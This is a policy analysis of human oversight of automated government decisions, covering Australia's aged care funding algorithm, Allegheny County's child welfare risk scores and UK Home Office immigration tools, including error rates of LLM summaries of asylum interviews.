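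An algorithm then converts the answers into a funding level. Emails and briefing notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how well their needs are already met, and the third covers "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of another person with the same abilities and help. If a widow cannot shower safely and her daughter comes twice a week to help, the difficulty would count in the first layer and the daughter's help in the second. Failing eyesight might count in the third.

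The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers. The third is a set of regression equations, which add up factors using weights estimated from data. An official noted in an email that the Rules do not contain these equations. The result is a level of Support at Home, a place in a separate home support programme, or a finding that the person does not qualify for ongoing help at home. A second algorithm sets the person's priority category for Support at Home.

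The assessor accepts the result on screen and prepares a support plan. An assessment delegate then makes the formal decision, approving access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act 2024 and deciding the level under section 78. But the Act requires the delegate to follow the criteria in the Rules, and the department interprets those criteria as allowing only the ongoing level set by the algorithm.

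A person therefore signs every decision but has no authority to disagree with it. A careful delegate might notice a wrong answer in the questionnaire and have it corrected. But if the answers are right and the level is still unsuitable, even the most careful delegate must approve it. The law requires this rubber stamp, so better training or lighter workloads would not change it.

The override button still exists. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) still has instructions for both accepting and overriding a recommendation. But a notice that officials drafted for the day before the change limited the button to short-term programmes, such as restorative or end-of-life care, and to residential care. It told assessors not to use the button to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. Talking points for phone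 calls to the assessment organisations said that the outcome "must be accepted by the assessor".

An assessor who overrides a level anyway must enter a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides as part of managing the organisations' contracts, but promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted. An override rate near zero would therefore show only that assessors were following an instruction.

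### What the trials tested

Officials prepared for the question of how anyone would know that the algorithm's outcome was correct, given that "we are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Their answer was that the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used their judgment when completing the questionnaire, and that the department would monitor the results.

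Those 22,002 assessments came from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023. The department hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to assess whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry did not review the modelling. Its opinion was mainly about a system that would operate alongside funding assessments in 2024–25, and it wrote that an important consideration in its review was the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision. It considered it "out of scope" to assess whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person.

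The consultants also thought it prudent to run such a system for a time without affecting anyone's funding. They understood that the department would test the model substantially and that the results would help determine how much responsibility a human kept. But a Senate inquiry later heard that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Any tests that informed the decision must therefore have taken place before that budget.

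There were gaps in the pilot data too. Assessors used the tests for incontinence and for depression in old age with fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people for each test. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for the tests, but it still leaves little data for estimating how much those conditions should count. Assessors also made very little use of the cognitive tests, including the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them. In a later prepared answer on whether assessors could override the outcome for First Nations people, officials wrote that assessors could not, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests within the tool.

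The department has since used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm, so the pilot is no longer its only evidence. But Webster, an opposition MP, says in the statement *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* that officials confirmed to senators that the current algorithm had no live trial before its launch. That is compatible with the department's figures, because the pilot tested the questions and collected answers to them. A trial of the algorithm would have run it alongside assessors making their own decisions, then examined the cases where its results differed from theirs.

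Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* says the designers linked answers to levels of support by having experts look at assessment answers and score the support each person would need. The article calls this a second-best option and says there are no studies of how well such integrated assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. It also argues that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests.

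The last point is too simple, because errors in separate tests can partly cancel if the algorithm adds the scores together, and people take only the tests their answers call for. But an error near a cut-off can move someone a whole level. The size of the combined error depends on the equations and the cut-offs, and somebody would have to measure it.

### What the review outcomes can show

An older person who disagrees with the level has 28 days after receiving the notice to ask the department to reconsider. People had made 989 such requests by early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. Webster cites the nearly six-fold increase as a reason to restore the override. The increase is a sign of discontent, but some of it may come from cases where an assessor thought the level was too low and could once have changed it. Now the person has to apply for a review.

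The department had finalised 606 requests. Aged Care Guide reports that it affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These groups total 541, leaving 65 unexplained. The department changed the decision in 59% of the 224 requests that clearly ended in a ruling on the decision itself, and in 22% of all finalised requests.

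It would be easy to read 59% as the algorithm's error rate, but the people who ask for a review are a small group and not a random one. Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong, a the chance that someone with a wrong decision seeks a review and gets a ruling, and b the same chance for someone whose decision is right. If the reviewers always reach the correct answer, then

share of rulings that change the decision = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

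The result depends on e and the ratio of a to b. Nobody has published that ratio, so several very different error rates could produce the observed 59%.

| How much likelier people with wrong decisions are to get a ruling | Error rate that would produce 59% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 59% |
| 5 times | 22% |
| 20 times | 7% |
| 100 times | 1.4% |

People who receive wrong decisions are presumably more likely to request a review, which points to the lower rows. But someone with dementia and no family nearby may badly need more care and be unable to write to the department within 28 days. For people like that, a wrong decision might not make a request any more likely.

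The reviews also provide almost no evidence about levels that are too high, since the people who receive them have no reason to object. The assumption about reviewers is doubtful too. If they have to follow the Rules as the department reads them, they can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but can't award a different level for the same answers. A person with accurate answers but an unsuitable level would then lose the review, and the decision would be counted among the 92 affirmed.

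Other evidence of mistakes has a similar selection problem. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These may well be real errors, but providers see the clients who are struggling, and they earn more when a client's funding rises. The Greens went further in a Senate motion, calling the tool "systematically under-assessing", Aged Care Insite reports. That may also be true, but showing it would take a representative sample.

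### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman also found that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and that the public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to results.

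The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. One was to give people a way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and to make the business rules and algorithms public. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in one of the released emails that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are fair, because the official meant that an expert could follow the equations, unlike the workings of a large neural network, while the Ombudsman was describing what an outsider could find out. The department published information about the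 classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 from 2024–25 in its defence. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But the investigators did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one, so the report does not show whether an assessor would have done better. It is still strong evidence that people cannot properly understand or contest their results.

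### The government's case

The government has a serious argument for taking discretion away from assessors. Money for aged care is limited, so a higher level for one person leaves less for the others. An assessor visiting someone at home has good reason to be generous because they see that person's difficulties but not the people still waiting. The department says the algorithm ensures that people with "similar characteristics and functional needs" get the same funding. The government also says the old system misallocated help, so that similar people could get different amounts.

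This closely matches Mashaw's model of bureaucratic rationality, and inconsistency between human decision-makers is a real problem. If Australian assessors differed as much as American disability judges do, the old system was unfair in a way few clients could have noticed, because they did not see each other's assessments.

A consistent algorithm can still be wrong, however, for example by placing everyone with a certain condition one level too low. Open Forum suggests that the levels may be systematically lower than the ones experts would set. If so, the cause could be a technical fault or the limited budget. A clinician considers how much help a person needs, while a government with a fixed sum considers what share of it each person should get, so they can reach different answers without either making a mistake. A professional override is a poor way to settle that disagreement because it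 would let each assessor set a small part of the budget.

The department has also blamed wrong results on the people who enter the answers, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that it had "missed the point". The department's explanation is probably partly right. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two experienced former assessors described cut corners, a lack of training and unrealistic targets, and said that interviews were moving to phone or online. Two accounts cannot show how common these problems are. If they are common, they weaken the case for both the algorithm and the override, because the algorithm would be working from poor answers and assessors with an override would be judging people they had never met.

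A delegate can ask for a correction within 42 days of a decision that contains an error. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of that year. The exceptional circumstances route would help some people whose situation the questionnaire doesn't capture. It would do little about a fault that puts thousands of people one level too low, because their circumstances wouldn't be exceptional.

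### Three proposals for bringing a person back

The government adopted the exceptional route under pressure. In April, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight. In June, the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool, but its scope excluded human oversight, as Egan reported in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (2026). In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among the settings that were speeding up older people's decline.

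Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, then introduced a bill to restore the override. It would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used and let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). The Senate passed the bill, though Labor, the governing party, voted against it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a government mechanism instead. The bill still needs to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority and is blocking it, according to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. The bill had not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no authority to replace a result.

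The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn an outcome if they believed the tool had under-identified someone's needs or priority. The Ombudsman instead recommended letting the delegate substitute a decision when the outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" that recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

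The assessor has spoken to the older person and may know something the questionnaire left out. The delegate decides from the information recorded in the tool, so they have little beyond what the algorithm already used. But the delegate has more distance from the person and could compare many files. A sensible combination would let the assessor propose a different level, with a written account of what the tool missed, and have the delegate decide.

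As Aged Care Insite describes it, the bill also allows assessors to correct a person's level of care only upwards, which is understandable because the complaints are about too little care. Every mistaken use of the override would therefore add to spending. If assessors raised the level of 100 people and 60 of them had been under-assessed, the other 40 would receive more than people with the same needs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm too little care does, and most people would probably accept some overpayment to prevent that harm. The government would still have to find the money or make others wait longer.

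### Judging the assessors as well as the algorithm

Experts' judgments went into the algorithm, which applies a kind of average of them to everyone, although critics tend to present the dispute as a clinician's judgment against a machine's. A single assessor knows more about the person being assessed but judges less consistently from one person to the next. Allowing overrides will improve decisions if what assessors learn outside the questionnaire helps more than their inconsistency hurts, but nobody has published a measurement of either effect.

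The petitioner's partner has a brain tumour that affects balance and strength. The old system placed the partner at level 3 of four. The algorithm placed them at level 3 of eight, which provides much less support, and they expect to give up the physiotherapy that helps them stay on their feet. The loss is serious, but this case alone does not show that the algorithm misapplied its own rules. The new rules may provide less for someone in this condition, and the earlier level was not checked for accuracy either.

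A fair test would not be very hard to run. Two assessors could separately visit each of several hundred older people and record a level before seeing the algorithm's. A clinical panel could then judge which level fitted each person best, without knowing the source of each level. Frequent disagreement between the two assessors would support the government's worry about consistency. If both often departed from the algorithm in the same direction, the questionnaire or the equations would probably be missing something. The department could also follow people for a year and record falls, hospital stays and moves into residential care, although the care they received would affect those results.

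Overrides from before November 2025 may be useful evidence. Each marks a case in which a professional disagreed with the tool, and a panel could review the case and judge who was right. Researchers have used real cases from child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study whether professionals catch bad scores. New evidence of this kind has become harder to collect in Australia, because assessors who disagree with a level but accept it as instructed leave no override on record.

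## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, the people who answer the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score for most of the families reported to them. They can still decide against the score, the kind of power that Australia took away from its aged care assessors. For about the first year and a half, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. The county disclosed the fault, which is unusual, and gave researchers its data. These data are probably the best field evidence on whether trained people can correct a system's mistakes.

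### From a phone call to an investigation

State law requires the county to investigate certain serious allegations, such as bodily injury and sexual abuse. Workers decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect. These discretionary cases made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). In an investigation, an investigator visits the home and talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and in severe cases a court may order the child's removal. A wrong screening decision can traumatize a family through a needless investigation or leave a child in danger because no one investigated.

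A call worker takes down the allegation and looks up the family in the county's records, which contain hundreds of items, including earlier reports, arrests and stays in foster care. Before 2016, workers had little guidance on how to weigh these records, and the county couldn't tell whether anyone had read them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses them into a score from 1 to 20.

The original version used two statistical models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care within two years if it did. The worker saw only one score, the highest that either model gave to any child in the report.

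A supervisor makes the final decision. In the original version, a foster care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag to investigate, but a supervisor could still override it and record the reasons. Below that level, staff could disagree with the score without special permission. It was therefore harder to leave a high-scoring family alone than to investigate a low-scoring one.

The worker reads the allegation and the records before running the tool, so they already know something about the family when the score appears. This fits professional-judgment review and differs from asking a person to approve a decision a machine has already made.

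### The fault and how workers responded

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions made before the tool's launch with decisions made after it, up to December 2017. The data covered 11,802 reports for which workers had a score and could choose how to act. The database queries that fed the tool's models were faulty and sometimes returned a zero where the records held another value, so a parent with three earlier reports might have appeared to have none.

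Because the records were intact, rerunning the model on them later gave the score each family should have had. Some of the new scores differed from the originals for more ordinary reasons, such as a change in which adult the county suspected. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, probably because the agency investigates as many as its staff can handle, but they chose different families after the launch. Among families whose correct score called for the mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

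| Reports | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown a score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All those shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Shown as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

When the score was too low, workers investigated about twice as often as they did for other families with the same displayed score. They were much worse at spotting scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they treated families with inflated scores much like other families with the same displayed score, and they investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly flagged.

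The 66% in the table includes mistaken flags, so workers must have accepted correct flags at a slightly higher rate. If 10–30% of the flags were mistaken, that rate was 67–70%. Workers therefore rejected 30–33% of correct flags, compared with 43% of mistaken ones. This gives a sensitivity of about 0.3, compared with roughly 2 for the imaginary reviewer A. The same calculation for the scores that were too low gives about 0.8.

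Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) repeated their earlier analysis with more robust methods in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They again found that workers overrode most misleading scores appropriately, but also found "a slight tendency of automation bias" where a decision not to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. The extra step may have discouraged some justified overrides.

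### An accidental seeded-error test

The software fault accidentally gave hotline workers false scores for real children, a test the county could not ethically have run on purpose. County records later showed which scores were wrong and how the workers had responded to them. Nobody knew about the test, so it could not have made the workers more careful.

However, the errors were not a random sample of what can go wrong. A false zero changes a score only if the family has something on record, and the worker could find that record by looking. The worker would find it harder to notice that a model gives too much weight to a true fact.

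The recalculated score is only what the model would have produced from correct data, not the right answer about a family. Later decisions offer some independent support for the workers' judgment. Investigators did not see the score, and they or their supervisors decided whether a family needed continuing help. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others. The workers had evidently picked out families that their colleagues also thought were in difficulty, although these figures do not cover the families they turned away.

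It is less clear that the workers noticed any errors. Workers who ignored the score and read the records would also have investigated more of the families whose score was too low, because the correct score summarises those same records. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated families who should have had the mandatory flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low. But the rate for such families had risen when the county introduced the tool, which is odd if the displayed score did not affect workers' decisions. The tool may have led workers to read the records more carefully in general, or the families with missing data may have faced more alarming allegations.

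Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions suggest that they are often indifferent to the score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that they disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. Such reviewers are a good safeguard against the system's errors but benefit little from its correct scores.

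### Racial disparity with and without the workers

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with 9 points under the workers' actual decisions.

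The county then sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* and got somewhat different numbers.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
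| Algorithm alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held up in the second analysis, but the finding that the algorithm was more accurate than the workers did not. In the first analysis, the algorithm was right 51.0% of the time and the workers 46.5%. In the second, the workers were right 50.4% of the time and the algorithm 48.4%, and the researchers concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

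The corrected data also made the racial gaps harder to compare. The researchers had chosen a cut-off of 15 partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as the workers had ordered. On the corrected data, the algorithm alone would have had about 59% of these children investigated, compared with 47% for the workers. The workers' gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every cut-off tried on the original data, so the direction of the result is probably sound, but its size depends on the cut-off. A gap is also not necessarily unfair, because one group of children may need more protection.

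In July 2021 the researchers watched and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors. The staff said they looked at the whole situation, including the allegation, which they thought the tool did not adequately consider. In one case the score was 20, the highest possible, because the family had a long history with public services. The worker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. In another case the score was 11, but the worker recommended investigating because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, past truancy and untreated dental problems.

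Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. One worker said that families with private insurance go to private therapists, whose records the county does not hold. Black families tend to have more contact with public services, so correcting for this would narrow the racial gap. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome". But five of the call workers said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. These explanations are plausible, but the staff gave them three years after the decisions, in interviews where the researchers showed them the statistics.

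A later evaluation by Rittenhouse and colleagues is more favourable to the tool. They used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare the racial gap in investigations before and after the launch. The gap had been 10.9 percentage points, and they estimate that the tool reduced it by 3.3 points. Most of the reduction came from the highest-risk reports, which the county investigates by default. Among those reports, the gap fell by 6 points, or about 65%.

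The county also missed fewer serious cases. The rate at which workers turned a report away and a child then went into foster care within six months fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. But by one measure, unnecessary investigations became more common in the highest-risk group.

Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county, so an independent replication would be valuable. The researchers object that Cheng and colleagues compared the workers with a policy that nobody intended to adopt. The objection is fair, but the two studies answer different questions and are compatible. Workers using the algorithm seem to have produced a smaller gap than either the algorithm alone or workers without it. The improvement over workers without the algorithm came largely from making a high score harder to disregard, so it doesn't support giving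 workers unlimited discretion.

### What made overriding useful

The workers knew what the caller had said, which the score did not include, and they could open the original records when the tool had misread them. The Australian official who signs a funding decision could not correct this kind of mistake as easily.

The workers also knew how to screen calls without a score, because they had done so before August 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this experience might have mattered, and asked whether people hired later would do as well. That question is more pressing now, since many of the county's current workers have presumably never screened calls without the tool.

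Whether the workers had enough time is harder to assess. The researchers mention that time to inspect the records was important, yet one reason for introducing the tool was that workers could not go through every record systematically. They may have had enough time to check what looked strange, which is less than a full review but still useful.

Staff could disagree with the screening tool, but some had more power to do so than others. They discussed doubtful reports with each other across their cubicles, and supervisors regularly approved overrides of the mandatory flag. But one call worker complained of having "very limited power" because supervisors made the final decision.

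Nobody varied these conditions separately, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. Automation bias is common in laboratory experiments, but the hotline result suggests it is weaker when trained people have their own evidence and a child's safety is at stake. The tool's lack of explanations may also have mattered. If the tool had displayed the data behind each score, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

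### Whether the decisions were right

Accuracy in these studies means agreement with later events. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child went into foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. But divorced parents sometimes report each other repeatedly out of spite, and a child is more likely to enter care once the agency is involved. The workers were also mainly judging whether a child was safe now, while the algorithm predicted events up to two years away. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) assessed a later version of the tool, again using outcomes such as repeat reports and removals.

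Hospital records are a better check because the agency doesn't create them. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another child protection agency, Grimon and Mills randomised workers' access to a risk score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access reduced children's hospitalisations for injury, perhaps because it let workers concentrate on other parts of the allegation. This is good evidence for giving professionals a score, though it doesn't show how often they were right to reject one.

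Discretion can also make decisions worse. Fogliato and colleagues cite bail research in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap. The Allegheny evidence comes from one county, and an agency willing to publicly report a fault in its own software may be better run than most.

Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the tool as still in use and as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it, but the county has changed the tool several times. Since late 2018 it has predicted only foster care placement. It now also recommends against investigating some low-scoring families, and workers can override that recommendation without a supervisor's approval. The faulty-score study therefore describes the first version and the people who used it.

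Families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the score, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, so a family that the county wrongly investigates has little chance to correct it. The workers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they did not normally find out what happened to the families they had investigated or turned away.

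## Home Office tools for asylum and immigration enforcement

Call workers in Allegheny County took down each allegation themselves and could open a family's records when a score looked wrong. Officials at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, also have the final say over their software's output, but two of the ministry's systems make that power harder to use well. One recommends enforcement steps against migrants, and caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting it. The other summarises asylum interviews, so the official deciding a claim may start from an account that leaves out something important.

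### Accepting and rejecting on the screen

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) searches Home Office records for people who meet the conditions for an enforcement step and lists them in order of priority. It applies fixed rules and does not learn from data. The Home Office first piloted it in 2016. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists IPIC among the tools that the immigration system is trialling or using.

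Privacy International, a London campaign group, analyses redacted copies of the training manuals, obtained through freedom of information requests, in its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office*. The manuals cover uses including preparing people for removal, tracing those who have absconded and passing details to other government agencies. In reply to an earlier inspection, the Home Office also listed "detention on reporting", which means detaining people when they attend a reporting centre.

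A manager sets up a group of caseworkers for one kind of step. For removals, the manager can filter cases by age or nationality, for example to fill a charter flight. A caseworker then opens a recommended case and sees tabs for personal details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family and vulnerability. Under the removals manual, caseworkers should also check two other Home Office databases before deciding whether the recommendation is appropriate.

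They can accept it, reject it or put it on hold, for instance to ask a manager. In removal cases, accepting and rejecting differ as follows.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason required | None | A choice from a menu, with an optional comment |
| Time to change the answer | 5 days | 20 days |
| Further work | Enter the action in the main casework system | Update other records so that IPIC does not recommend the person again |

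Privacy International argues in *Automating the hostile environment* that this design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations, particularly when they face backlogs and demanding targets. Rejecting one may take little extra effort, since a caseworker can pick "reason not listed" and write nothing more, and accepting one also creates work. But only a caseworker who rejects a recommendation has to give a reason on the spot.

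In the terms of signal detection theory, this raises the caseworker's criterion for rejecting a recommendation but leaves their sensitivity unchanged. Suppose a caseworker thinks that wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are equally bad. If both took the same effort, they would reject any recommendation that was more likely wrong than right. If the trouble of rejecting seems a fifth as bad as a mistake, they will reject only when

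q > (1 − q) + 0.2

where q is the chance that the recommendation is wrong. That happens when q is above 60%. The caseworker would still reject the obvious mistakes, but would now let through the doubtful cases between 50% and 60%.

The Home Office collects explanations for a good reason, to find faults in the rules and the data. Accuracy-focused review needs this feedback, but caseworkers give it only when they reject a recommendation. When they accept a wrong one, there is no explanation to examine. Asking for a reason in both cases, such as which record the caseworker checked, would remove the imbalance and produce more useful data.

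Requiring reviewers to give a reason would not help if software supplied it. The Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag, and it filled in part of the form recording the review's outcome. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved effort. However, Privacy International cites a Home Office letter from May 2024 that mentions an automated recommendation in one person's case.

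The time limits for changing a decision are harder to interpret. Officials have four times as long to turn a rejection into an acceptance as to do the opposite, so they have more opportunity to change their minds in favour of enforcement than against it. The reason may be administrative, since accepted cases have to move on and rejected ones can wait. The limits also vary, and for people refused under the EU Settlement Scheme, acceptances and rejections both take effect when the next weekly batch arrives. Still, if the aim were to avoid serious mistakes, officials would have longer to reverse acceptances, which can lead to someone's detention or removal.

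The information available to the caseworker matters at least as much as the buttons. Suppose IPIC recommends preparing a man's removal, but he made a human rights claim last week and officials cannot remove him while it is pending. If a colleague has recorded the claim, the caseworker will find it by checking the databases. If nobody has recorded it, the caseworker will probably miss it too, because IPIC draws on the same Home Office records. The man does not know about the recommendation, so he has no reason to get in touch. Workers in Allegheny County could get information from the caller, but the caseworker here has no such source outside the system.

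### The Home Office's reply and the regulator

According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations. The department says it has no targets for accepting or rejecting them and that it encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation leads to no action until a member of staff enters the action in the casework system. The Home Office also checks a random sample of data from its rules every year.

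The absence of targets helps, because managers are not directly asking caseworkers to accept recommendations. The extra step before an action goes ahead could also be a safeguard, but only if someone looks at the case again instead of just typing the accepted recommendation into another system.

Managers can produce reports on everything caseworkers did in IPIC over a week, a month or six months, so the Home Office should be able to count how often caseworkers accept its recommendations. In *Automating the hostile environment*, Privacy International gives no acceptance rate and infers the danger from the tool's design. An acceptance rate would be as hard to interpret as an override rate.

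The Home Office could learn more from an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers had to give a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. Officials who did not know which half a case came from could then review a sample of the decisions. If the caseworkers who had to explain acceptances rejected more recommendations, and most of the extra rejections were justified, then caseworkers using the present screen are accepting some wrong recommendations.

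The Home Office withheld parts of the manuals because people who knew how it sets priorities might make themselves look like a low priority. The ICO accepted this argument. It is plausible for the filters, but it wouldn't apply to an overall acceptance rate or to the error rate from the yearly checks, because knowing those figures wouldn't help anyone avoid enforcement.

The ICO also accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool and does no profiling. But it was ruling on a freedom of information request, and noted that the data protection arguments were mostly irrelevant to that request. Privacy International says the Home Office's own data protection assessment had acknowledged profiling. In August 2025 the group asked the ICO to investigate both tools, arguing in part that some of their decisions may in effect be solely automated, which the law restricts. Privacy International's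 *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) lists the complaint and its annexes but no ruling from the ICO.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

Asylum claims often depend on what the claimant says in an interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to summarise the transcript for the decision-maker. All asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. Both run on GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which presents the results of a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group.

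The Home Office says that people decide and the summary only helps them. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in April 2026 that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which decision-makers logged 334 cases with AI summaries and 95 in a comparison group without them. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts, a 32% saving, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results in both groups.

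That last finding is reassuring only about the summaries that decision-makers received. Technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. The pilot therefore did not test what happens when decision-makers also receive the faulty summaries. Since April 2026, most summaries have gone out without such a check.

The Home Office also interviewed 11 users to check for over-reliance. None thought the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. Their answers are weak evidence, because people who rely too much on a machine seldom notice it. The Home Office acknowledged that the evaluation was small and recommended a full one after deployment.

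The time saved is also in some tension with the rule about reading everything. Illingworth (2026), who went through the documents for the newsletter Slow AI, points out that the 23 minutes saved are minutes of reviewing the transcript. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This goes slightly too far, because a summary might help someone find their way around a transcript, or return to one they had read weeks earlier, and they could then read it faster without skipping anything.

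But some pilot users said they saved little time, because the summary did not show where in the transcript its statements came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple. These users presumably spent most of the time they saved trying to check the summary. If so, the users who saved the most time may have been those who checked least.

It isn't clear that the tool has sped up the system overall. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. The tool may not be the cause, since staffing and the backlog of claims also changed.

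### How often the summaries fail

Between April and July 2026, specialists at the Home Office checked 203 summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45, which leaves 19 unexplained. Any summary that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, and 30 of these 56 failed the second review.

If the 203 were a random sample, 45 failures would mean a failure rate of 22%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 28%. Other ways of counting give different rates.

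| What counts as a failure | Failures | Rate | 95% interval if the sample was random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the second review | 30 of 203 | 15% | 11–20% |
| Failed the first review | 45 of 203 | 22% | 17–28% |
| Failed the first review, leaving out the 19 | 45 of 184 | 24% | 19–31% |
| Failed the first review, counting all 19 as failures | 64 of 203 | 32% | 26–38% |
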